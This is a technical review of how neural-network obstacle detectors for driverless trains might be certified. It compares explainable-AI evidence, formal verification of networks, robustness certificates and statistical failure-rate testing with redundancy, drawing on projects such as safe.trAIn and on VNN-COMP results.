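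TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reaches a similar verdict. The prototype did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres, and the evidence was less mature than is normal for conventional software. Both assessors considered the general approach promising but wanted a more thorough implementation. They also noted that the project had not examined whether its software tools were reliable enough. This matters for explanations too, because a programming error in a tool that draws heat maps could make a faulty detector look sound.

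Röhrig also reports that the partners added a section to the technical safety report, called "section 2½", for the uncertainties typical of machine learning. It deals especially with dangerous malfunctions that tests had revealed but developers could not correct, often because they could not change the network's behaviour in a targeted way without side effects. Better explanations might not solve this problem, because even if one showed why a detector misses people beside a certain kind of mast, retraining the detector would still be risky.

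For conventional software, assessors mostly check whether developers have followed the rules. For this system, they had to judge an argument written for one specific application, and the outcome depended strongly on their own expertise. In practice, the project's experts would set the threshold for "explainable enough" and the assessor would decide whether to believe them, so another assessor could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

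One way to rely less on heat maps is to use a more readable network. Siemens Mobility developed a second person detector with only three layers, which Meller and colleagues say gives it good explainability. Their architecture provided for separate processing paths, some chosen for performance and others for explainability. According to Röhrig, however, the project considered dissimilar paths but did not implement them.

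### Explanations on a moving train

The EU project SAFEXPLAIN gave explanations a role both in certification and once the system was in service. The Spanish research centre IKERLAN ran its railway case. The two project teams knew of each other's work, and Röhrig mentions a limited exchange of information at a colloquium on AI.

Explanations generated while the train is in service could help where safe.trAIn's safety case was weakest. Three of the four open concerns (corner cases, uncertainty and data drift) require a monitor on the running train. Such a monitor might compare the network's internal responses with those recorded during testing, and slow the train if they differed too much. The safety case would then need to state how often the monitor misses a wrong output and how often it slows the train unnecessarily. Nobody would have to understand the explanation while the train was moving.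 But the monitor would have to be reliable in situations its developers had not foreseen, and that same requirement makes the original detector hard to verify.

### What fifteen experts expected

The difficulties in safe.trAIn may have been specific to one project with too little data. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader view, though it is not specifically about railways. It reports interviews, held between January and March 2024, with 15 people who knew both explainable AI and certification. All of them came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers recruited them from their own professional networks. The results show what informed practitioners thought, but not how common each opinion is.

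Many of the experts had successfully used explanations to find errors in models, check during development whether a model's behaviour was plausible, and understand their data better. Explanations also helped AI specialists talk to experts in the field where the system would be used. Developers often chose SHAP because it was free and easy to use, although they knew it had been criticised. Projects failed when the intended readers could not understand the explanations or had no time for them, or when nobody had the expertise to check whether a correlation was genuine.

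Some of the experts expected explanations to have little influence on certification, either because it would depend on other requirements, such as performance thresholds, or because explanations of complex systems can never be robust and complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that anything that reveals dangerous defects belongs in certification. They also saw explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal proof, with human inspectors still making the decision.

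Almost all of them doubted that anyone can really measure explainability, or thought that doing so would require at least user studies. This is a serious obstacle to setting a pass mark. Fresz and colleagues point out that the road vehicle standard ISO 21448 already recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts, and that developers could use this analysis as a pass-or-fail criterion. This is more practical than requiring a model to be "explainable" because it is narrower. A developer could fail a person detector for relying on platform edges without defining how understandable a detector should be.

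Two of the experts raised a problem with the certification process. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standards, and generally assume that the evidence is correct. But a manufacturer can submit a wrong explanation in good faith, because the method that produced it may misrepresent the network. Either the manufacturer would have to guarantee that its explanations are correct, which the researchers consider hardly possible at present, or certifiers would have to examine how each explanation was produced. To do that, certifiers would need to know a great deal about explanation methods.

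Another expert noted that certifiers have relied on two assumptions about conventional software. The first is that a test result holds for a whole class of similar inputs, and the second is that competent programmers do not write programs that fail in completely unpredictable ways. Neither assumption is safe for a trained network. Explanations would be far more valuable to certifiers if they could show which images the network treats alike, and so restore the first assumption.

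### Whether an explanation has carried a safety claim

In safe.trAIn, explanations were formally part of the safety argument, but the assessor did not find the heat maps convincing. The results the partners could act on were the weaknesses analysts found in the detector, which helped the developers whether or not anyone accepted the findings as proof of safety. The interviewed experts reported a similar difference in their own work between helping developers and proving safety. Explanations would need to be more reliable if they were used for diagnosis in service, as SAFEXPLAIN proposes, because a wrong one could leave a train running at full speed.

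*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) proposes using explanations to support a claim directly. Developers would divide the operational design domain into many small parts, such as "person on straight track in light snow", and specify the required behaviour for each with examples. They would then use explanation methods to identify which elements of the network produce this behaviour. An assessor could trace a requirement to those elements, much as one can trace a requirement for an interlocking to a line of its logic. Thomas and Conrad think this approach, combined with other measures, might qualify a learned component for basic integrity or perhaps a low safety integrity level.

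They propose the idea but report no experiment. The main difficulty is that an element active when the network detects a person in snow may not be necessary for that detection, and may also affect many other outputs. Engineers could test the link by switching off the identified elements. If the network then missed people in snow but still found them in all other conditions, an assessor would have checkable evidence for the explanation. If detection got worse in all conditions, engineers could again trace the requirement only to the network as a whole.

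## The case for proving properties of the network

Engineers who cannot trace a requirement to any part of a network can still try to prove that the network as a whole meets it. On this view, an assessor needs a guarantee about the outputs, and a proof can provide one even if nobody understands the weights. Model checkers already provide such guarantees for interlockings. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call guarantees about networks "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical applications. They run a yearly contest for verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs.

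### How a verifier works

A verifier receives a network f, a set X of inputs and a property P that the outputs should have. It then tries to settle one question:

Does f(x) have property P for every x in X?

For a photograph of a track worker, X could contain every image in which each pixel value is within two grey levels of the original, and P could be that "human" gets the highest score. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample, or no answer if it runs out of time. X is too large to test image by image, so the verifier has to analyse all the images together.

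The basic technique is bound propagation. The verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each output. Many networks apply a simple function called ReLU between layers, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider an invented network with one input x between −1 and 1:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the simplest upper bound on y is 2, which neither proves nor disproves the property. The bound is too loose because a and b can never both be 1.

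Branch-and-bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is negative, then a is 0 and y is still at most 1. The property holds in both cases, so it holds everywhere. The verifier splits any undecided case again, while also searching for counterexamples.

Better verifiers avoid many splits by tracking how each unit depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without a split. The best tools of 2026 combined linear bounds like these with branch-and-bound and ran many cases at once on graphics processors.

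Proving properties of a network is difficult because there can be so many cases to check. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that, without functions such as ReLU, a network would reduce to linear formulas that standard methods handle easily. Each ReLU unit that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of possible cases, so 300 such units give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

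A cleverer verifier could skip most of these cases, but probably not for every network, because the problem is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates why, by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and a condition such as "A or not B or C" can become a single unit:

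ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

This unit is 0 if the condition is true and 1 if it is false. Other units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. If a verifier proves that the condition units can never all be 0, it has proved that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The early success came from aviation. A prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, used 45 small neural networks. Each network has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, 300 ReLU units in six layers, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of these networks with a solver that put off splitting each ReLU as long as possible. The solver handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

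The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The winner often needed about two seconds. The tools found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so the networks broke the stated property in about a quarter of the questions. Each counterexample is a specific encounter that an engineer can replay.

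This was possible because the network has only five inputs. Each input is a physical quantity, so engineers can write a property such as "if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, do not advise a sharp turn". The verifier can also split the range of each input. Halving all five ranges produces 32 smaller regions, each with tighter bounds. Doing the same for the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image would produce so many regions that their count would have more than 45,000 digits. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on the ReLU units, as De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) explain in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*.

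### What sizes of network the tools can handle

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Its results varied greatly between kinds of network, as these figures from Ladner and colleagues show.

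| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 45 |

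The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG16 but only 62% of those about transformers a thousand times smaller. According to De Palma and colleagues, difficulty depends most on how many units could be either active or inactive for inputs within X. Some of the VGG16 questions allowed only a single pixel to change, so most units probably stayed in one state.

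The traffic-sign result is discouraging for transport. Two of the three classifiers recognised more than 95% of German test signs, yet the winning verifier could not prove robustness in any of the 45 cases and found counterexamples in 36. It proved 66 of 72 properties for a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, but the images were only 52 by 52 pixels.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When each pixel value could change by two grey levels, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly and was provably stable on 66.0%. For a version trained for changes of eight grey levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These results fall far short of safe.trAIn's target of missing at most 1% of obstacles, although sorting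 photographs into ten classes is a different task from detecting a person on the track.

### Whether an assessor can trust the verifier

A proof is unreliable if the program that produced it has bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers accept a proof unless another tool produces a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. Nobody refuted them, but ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

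Rounding can invalidate a proof, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the computer on a train rounds after each operation. If two scores are almost equal, the real system can give a different output from the one in the proof. The competition's organisers now check every counterexample in one fixed software setup, and they acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results in another. A developer would have to prove the property with enough margin to cover the rounding on the train's hardware.

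The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every positive answer, which is what Seisenberger and colleagues wanted from model checkers. This would be especially useful for tools such as Vibecheck, the runner-up, which two researchers produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Vibecheck received no penalties. If a small, trusted program could check its proofs, an assessor would not have to consider how Vibecheck's own code was written.

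### Certificates from Lipschitz networks

Developers can also design a network so that a guarantee comes with each output. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider Lipschitz networks promising for this purpose. Let s(x) be the list of scores for image x. The network has Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number for which

‖s(x₁) − s(x₂)‖ ≤ K ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of images, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squares. A small K means that a small change to the image cannot change the scores much. Engineers control K through the layers, because the stretching in successive layers multiplies. Ten layers that each stretch differences by up to 3 could together stretch them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer stretches them at all.

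Suppose K is 1 and the "human" score leads the next one by 0.9. The shortest way to close this gap is to lower the top score by 0.45 and raise the second by 0.45, which moves the list of scores by

√(0.45² + 0.45²) = 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.64

The scores cannot change by more than the image does, so a change to the image must have a length of at least 0.64 to alter the output. Computing this length, called the certified radius, takes one run of the network and no search for a proof.

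With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a certified radius of 0.64 does not cover brightening a whole 224-by-224 colour image by one grey level out of 255. The image has 150,528 values, and the length of an even change across all of them is √150,528, or about 388, times the change to each value. The radius therefore allows an even change of only 0.64/388, or about 0.0016 per value, which is 0.4 of a grey level.

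Most railways are certain to have fog. Fog that brightens every value by 20 grey levels moves the image by about 30, or 48 times the certified radius. A speck of dirt that darkens a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by 100 levels moves it by about 14, or 21 times the radius. The detector may well cope with both, but the certificate does not guarantee this. The certificate does rule out finely tuned noise, a kind of attack that the safe.trAIn partners considered extremely unlikely on a train.

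The certificate also guarantees only that the output stays the same, not that it is correct. If the network misses a worker in dark clothing and "no obstacle" leads by 0.9, the certified radius is again 0.64, and the network is guaranteed to miss the worker in every image within that radius. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest using a low certificate as a signal to switch to a fallback, such as a slower method or a person. This would catch low-confidence outputs but would miss errors the network makes with high confidence.

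Randomised smoothing provides similar certificates for networks of any design. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most common output as the answer. A small change to the original image can shift the share of votes only slightly. The usual formula is

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a lower limit on the winner's true share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 1,000 copies all produce "human", engineers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.25, the radius is then 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62.

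Like the Lipschitz radius, this radius is small compared with the change fog makes to an image. Smoothing would also take 20 seconds per image, as LIME does with 1,000 copies. That is too slow for a moving train unless the computer can process many copies at once. The noise, at about 64 grey levels, could hide a distant person who covers only a few pixels.

### Explanations with a proof attached

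Verifiers can also produce a more reliable kind of explanation than a heat map. Let S be a set of inputs, such as the pixels along a platform edge. S is a sufficient explanation for the output on image x if

f(z) = f(x) for every image z that agrees with x on S and differs from it by at most ε elsewhere

As long as the inputs in S keep their values, the output provably stays the same, whatever the others do within the stated range.

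To find such a set, a program starts with every input fixed. It frees one input and uses a verifier to check whether the output can now change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the input stays free; otherwise, the program fixes it again. The program then moves on to the next input. A small image of 784 pixels can require solving 784 separate verification problems.

A proof could conclusively expose the fault in the detector that relies on platform edges. If the platform edge alone is sufficient for "human", the network gives that output whether or not a person is present. But the permitted change, ε, has to be large enough to erase the person from the image. If ε is small, the person remains visible in every permitted image, and the proof would show much less. A large ε also makes verification harder.

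The order in which the program frees the inputs also matters, because an image can have several sufficient sets. Suppose the person's outline and the platform edge are each enough on their own. If the program frees the platform edge first, it returns the outline as its explanation, and the engineers are reassured and miss the fault. The proof is correct in either order, so an assessor should ask for searches in more than one.

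Speed was the main obstacle until recently. Earlier methods could find explanations with no superfluous inputs only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units, but De Palma and colleagues worked with about 230,000. Their method sorts the inputs into those that can provably vary without changing the output, those for which the verifier found a change that alters it, and those the verifier could not decide. On handwritten digits the method averaged 74 minutes per image, compared with about four hours for a conventional search with the same verifier. On small colour photographs it averaged 109 minutes, compared with seven hours. Each average covers only three images.

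The digit explanations were also too large to be of much use to an engineer. On average they contained 457 of the 784 pixels, more than half the image, and the verifier had reached no decision on 249 of those pixels.

In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) reduced the work by checking for one dangerous confusion at a time, such as a network reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. This suits EPSF's camera, where only some confusions are dangerous. Their program, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the output towards the dangerous alternative. A binary search then finds how far down the ranking ViTaX can go before the guarantee fails, which takes about ten verification problems for 784 pixels. On traffic signs, ViTaX took 47 seconds per explanation, compared with 1,536 seconds for an earlier method, VeriX.

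However, the comparison unfairly favors ViTaX because the two methods prove different things. VeriX holds the explanation fixed and lets the rest of the image vary, whereas ViTaX varies only the sensitive pixels (about 31 on average for the traffic signs) and holds the rest fixed. Almost any real disturbance would change those other pixels too.

ViTaX also explained digit classifiers with up to 694,000 parameters in under 70 seconds, but it used a different solver, CP-Star, from the NNV toolbox. CP-Star appears to be NNV's method for larger networks, which is based on conformal prediction and, according to NNV's developers, gives only probabilistic guarantees. If so, the explanations for the larger networks are statistical estimates, not proofs.

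Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied additive models in which small neural networks replace the readable curves. They proved that the search may require exponentially many calls to a verifier once each network can combine even a few inputs. The search is manageable if the inputs fall into small groups that do not interact with each other.

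With such groups, their method found the smallest explanations for nine tables of data, such as loan applications and medical records. The explanations contained between 2% and 31% of the inputs on average and took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes to find. On the COMPAS data about re-arrests, they averaged 20% of the inputs and took 40 seconds, while a simple search in a fixed order took 22 minutes and gave explanations averaging 32%. These are the most useful provable explanations so far, but they concern structured data, for which Rudin would say a readable model is enough.

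### Properties that engineers can write down

The main objection to proving properties of the network is that a verifier, however fast, needs a written property to check, and nobody can write "detects people" as a condition on pixels.

One reply is to prove narrower properties. In the competition's YOLO benchmark, the detector must still report the object it found in the original image, with sufficient confidence, after any permitted change. The original image replaces the missing definition, so the proof covers only images very close to it. If engineers proved this for 10,000 images of people, the guarantee would cover those images and their close variations, but no others.

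Networks that take measurements as input allow broader properties. Collins Aerospace contributed the networks in the table that predict how long an aircraft component will last. Some of their properties require the prediction to move in the right direction when the readings change, and others require it to stay within an expected range when the readings are within set ranges. Seven of the tools settled all 62 questions. A railway could check for similar properties in a network that monitors point machines, for example that a higher motor current never lowers the fault score.

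A property can also compare two networks, and the new specification format that the competition adopted in 2026 allows this. Engineers could use it to check whether a retrained detector ever outputs "no obstacle" for an image in X that the old version classified as "human", without having to define a person. The proof would still be limited to an X small enough for the verifier to handle.

The most ambitious reply is to state properties in terms of the scene instead of the pixels. One benchmark takes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images and joins it to a second network, which generates the image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands, which makes it resemble ACAS Xu. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about whether the steering stayed close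 to a simple formula, and 59 of the answers were proofs.

A railway could try this with a network that generates images of people on the track at any chosen distance, in any clothing and light. A verifier might prove that the detector outputs "human" for every image the generator can produce of a person between 50 and 300 metres away. The proof would rely on the generator's definition of a person, so somebody would have to show that its images include everyone who might walk onto a real track. The safe.trAIn partners left that problem with synthetic images open.

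Fog might be easier to describe. If engineers model it as a blend of the original image with plain grey, a single number controls its density, so the verifier has to cover only a line of images instead of a 150,528-dimensional ball. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a realistic model would also need the distance to each part of the scene.

Such proofs are still far from covering the camera movements a train might experience. In a benchmark for indoor robots, a network must recognise the same object after the camera shifts or turns slightly, and the best tools settled 99 of 100 questions. But the movements were only about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and tilting a train's camera by half a degree would be 2,000 times as much. The benchmark also lets each pixel vary independently within a range. This includes many images that no camera movement could produce,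 which makes larger movements harder to verify than they need to be.

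## The case for relying on measured failure rates

Verification requires a written property to check, whereas testing requires only the right answer for each test scene, which people can usually supply. Some engineers would therefore accept a detector the way railways accept a relay, because measurements show that it rarely fails dangerously. In their view, the network can stay opaque because the harm comes from missed obstacles rather than unexplained outputs. However, measuring such a low failure rate takes a large amount of evidence.

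### Test hours without a failure

Suppose a detector fails dangerously λ times per hour on average, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a clean run so long that a detector failing at rate λ would complete it at most 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20/λ ≈ 3/λ

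A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, collects 5 million hours a year.

| Target per hour | Hours needed without a dangerous failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 6 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 600 years |

A single dangerous failure raises the required operating time to about 4.7/λ, or from 6 years to nine and a half. Retraining resets the count to zero, because the earlier hours were run with a different network. A record without failures is also weak evidence unless someone would have noticed a missed obstacle, so the trains would need drivers or another reliable way of recording obstacles throughout. A large operator willing to wait could perhaps demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ this way, but no operator could demonstrate 10⁻⁹.

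### Counting obstacles instead of hours

Nearly all of those hours would pass on empty track, where a detector has nothing to miss. Engineers can save time by testing it on obstacles directly and converting the result:

dangerous failures per hour = obstacles per hour × probability of missing one

If a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows one miss in 100,000 encounters. By the same rule as before, showing this takes about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. A target of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 3,000, and safe.trAIn's target of missing at most 1% of obstacles takes about 300.

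In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) makes a similar conversion for an emergency braking system on aircraft. Pai uses the safety objectives for the whole system to derive the minimum performance of the object detector and of the network inside it. Developers often leave this relationship unclear.

The conversion depends heavily on how often obstacles appear. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) assumes two events a day for a driverless freight train, a figure that includes degraded images, such as those taken in dense fog, as well as obstacles. At that frequency, even the 10⁻⁷ target allows only one miss in about 830,000 events. A developer could make the test easier by assuming fewer events, so an assessor should ask where the frequency came from.

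Encounters also have to be independent. A camera that films one person for 20 seconds at 25 images a second produces 500 images but only one encounter, because a network that misses the person in one image will probably miss them in the next.

In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) compared safety objectives with the performance of learned components, using one example from rail and one from road transport. They concluded that performance fell far short of the objectives. This is hard to dispute for a single detector, because a year later Gleirscher and colleagues put the best published error probability for camera-based detection at about 2%, which is 2,000 times too high for a limit of one in 100,000.

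### What redundancy buys

If one detector cannot be good enough, several might be. For two detectors A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

Suppose two obstacle detectors, A and B, each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. If B misses a tenth of the obstacles that A misses, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. B's failure rate when tested alone is the same in both cases.

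Independence would also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss to support a miss rate of one in 1,000, and they can test both detectors on the same encounters. Supporting a joint miss rate of one in a million directly would take 3 million.

Gleirscher and colleagues built a complete safety calculation on this idea. It covers a freight train running at up to 120 km/h, because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds. They chose a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, arguing that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would.

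The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. The full system has three of these modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. Developers would build the voters and ordinary software to SIL 4, so the calculation leaves out systematic errors in those parts.

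With a miss probability of 0.04 per channel, the figures are as follows.

| Part of the system | Calculation | Probability of missing an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | assumed | 0.04 |
| One module | 0.04² | 0.0016 |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Multiplying the last figure by two events in 24 hours gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, almost 300 times lower than the target. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system, using only cameras, could already be certified for slow freight trains. They quote a failure rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but their formula gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This error does not affect the final figure.

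The result depends on all six channels being independent. If one event in 10,000 defeated every channel, perhaps a person in grey clothing against grey ballast at dusk, the system would fail about 8 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, 83 times the target. To meet the target, such events would have to be rarer than one in 830,000. Confirming that by testing would take about 2.5 million events, so showing independence would bring back the testing burden that redundancy was supposed to remove.

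Redundancy also makes unnecessary braking more frequent. Any channel can stop the train, so if each of the six raised a false alarm once in 100 hours, the train would brake needlessly about every 17 hours.

Existing rail standards are also an obstacle. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, under EN 50129, redundancy counts as protection against random hardware faults but not against mistakes that a network has learned. They therefore use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, under which a safety case can account for such mistakes. UL 4600 sets no numerical targets for safety integrity levels, and its examples mostly concern road vehicles.

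In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) propose applying the American standard only to perception and keeping the European standards for the rest of the train. They think driverless freight trains and metros could be certified this way, but not driverless high-speed passenger trains. Freight trains carrying dangerous goods would need a driver, because the argument that few people are at risk may not hold for them.

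### Can anyone show that two detectors fail independently?

Separate cameras and power supplies make hardware faults largely independent, but two channels may still misjudge the same scenes. Gleirscher and colleagues propose using explanations to check whether they do. This is an unusual use of explanations because they don't have to be understandable to people.

For every test image, an explanation method marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's result, producing one series of black-and-white pictures per channel. A chi-squared test, a standard check of whether two quantities vary together, then compares the two series. If the test finds dependence, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues treat the channels' misses as independent and multiply their probabilities.

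That last step is weak. Two good detectors should both respond to the person, so their essential pixels would move together from image to image, and the test could reject the pair that engineers want. Passing the test would not prove much either, because one channel might rely on heads and the other on legs, and both could still miss a person too dark to distinguish from the background. A miss depends on the whole scene, including its light and contrast, which the marked pixels do not fully capture.

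Fog, snow and sandstorms can cause all the cameras to fail together. The design relies on at least one channel detecting that its images have become uniform or noisy, which then stops the train. This should work in dense fog, but in a thin mist that hides only distant people, the images would still contain plenty of visible shapes, so the channels might not detect a problem.

Engineers could count joint misses instead. In 10,000 independent encounters, a channel with a miss probability of 0.04 should miss about 400 obstacles. If a second channel is independent and equally good, it should miss about 16 of those 400. If it misses 60, the product rule understates the probability of a joint miss almost fourfold. This test is practical for a pair of mediocre channels, but not for all six. If all six are independent, the expected number of obstacles they all miss in 10,000 encounters is 0.00004,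 so observing none is almost no evidence of independence. Testing every pair is not enough either, because the channels can be independent in pairs without being independent as a group.

Explanations are better at disproving that two networks fail independently than at proving it. If heat maps show that both networks rely on platform edges, engineers have found a shared weakness they can test, and they can stop multiplying the two failure probabilities. Networks trained on the same dataset are likely to share such weaknesses. Combining a camera with radar or a laser scanner is a stronger design because darkness does not affect the added sensor as it does the camera, though a person lying between the rails could be hard for all of these sensors to detect.

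### Other ways to lower the error rate

Besides using different models, Alecu and colleagues examined several techniques, including temporal redundancy, which combines the results from successive images. It helps mainly against momentary problems such as glare. Successive images show the same person in the same coat and the same light, so a network that misses the person in one image is likely to miss them in the next. If the misses were independent, a network that misses a person in one image out of ten would miss them in all of ten successive images only once in 10 billion such sequences.

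A reject option lets the network return no answer when its confidence is low. The train can then treat a doubtful image as showing an obstacle, which causes more false alarms. The option does not catch errors the network makes with high confidence.

Conformal prediction, which the Alstom engineers used for track circuits, can set the detector's threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of obstacles on average. *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection* (Andéol and Masséna, 2025) applied a broader version to trackside signals, because earlier methods usually covered only part of the task, such as locating an object. But to guarantee a miss rate of at most α, developers need at least 1/α − 1 labelled examples, so a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 labelled obstacles. This is fewer than the 300,000 needed for 95% confidence in one particular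 detector, because a guarantee on average is weaker.

### Looking inside the network to choose tests

Peleska and colleagues accept that plain sampling takes too long. Gleirscher and colleagues cite an estimate that confirming a misclassification probability of 10⁻¹² would take 10¹³ images. Peleska and colleagues propose working out which images the network treats alike instead.

Two obstacle images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing on the way. Engineers calculate these classes from the trained network, then draw random images from a large collection of obstacles until every class has appeared at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, familiar to anyone who has tried to complete a set of picture cards. With 100 equally common classes, it takes on average

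100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 images

The last few classes take up much of the effort, and rare classes take longer still.

There might also be a further class that the tests never reached, full of obstacles that the network misses. Peleska and colleagues estimate how probable such a class could be and add this to the measured error, so the total is

p(measured error) + p(undetected class)

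This improves on code coverage, but the earlier arithmetic still applies. If an undetected class accounts for a share p of all encounters, the chance that n random encounters all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, and reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3/p encounters. For a class that makes up one in 100,000 encounters, that is about 300,000 encounters. Engineers would also have to recalculate the classes and repeat the tests after retraining.

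A system with a low average failure rate is not always safe either. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) warns that purely statistical measures may not reveal rare situations in which a system consistently performs badly. Its method was developed with a proposed driverless light-rail system in Berlin in mind. Suppose one person in 100,000 on the track uses a wheelchair, and a detector misses all of them but nobody else. Its miss rate is one in 100,000, so it would still meet the 10⁻⁹ target in the earlier example. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. A separate target for each group of people would address the problem, but checking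 each target would require encounters with people in that group.

### Where the encounters would come from

Public rail data falls far short of these numbers. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), a paper on urban driving data, attributes this to trains usually running in closed surroundings, where perception has been less of a concern than on roads. *RailGoerl24* lists seven earlier open datasets with labelled people, all relatively small. One of them, *OSDaR23* (2023), was the first public rail dataset to combine several kinds of sensor. The infrastructure company DB InfraGO has since produced a larger one, which developers can request. It has 7,052,055 labels but only 88.2 minutes of recordings, according to *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026).

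The millions of labels greatly overstate the number of independent tests. Annotators first marked each object in the laser data, and software projected the marks into the images from the other sensors, so one person standing beside the track can be labelled in the data from several sensors at every moment. The number of sequences is a better measure. The last column below is still optimistic, because it treats every sequence, or every single image in the case of RailSem19, as an independent encounter with a person and assumes that the detector finds everyone.

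| Dataset | Size | Lowest miss rate it could support with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | 8,500 images | 0.04% |
| *OSDaR23* | 45 sequences | 6% |
| *RailGoerl24* | 61 sequences | 5% |
| DB InfraGO | 263 sequences | 1.1% |

A limit of one in 100,000 is 0.001%. Developers also want these recordings for training, but they cannot then use the same ones for an unbiased test.

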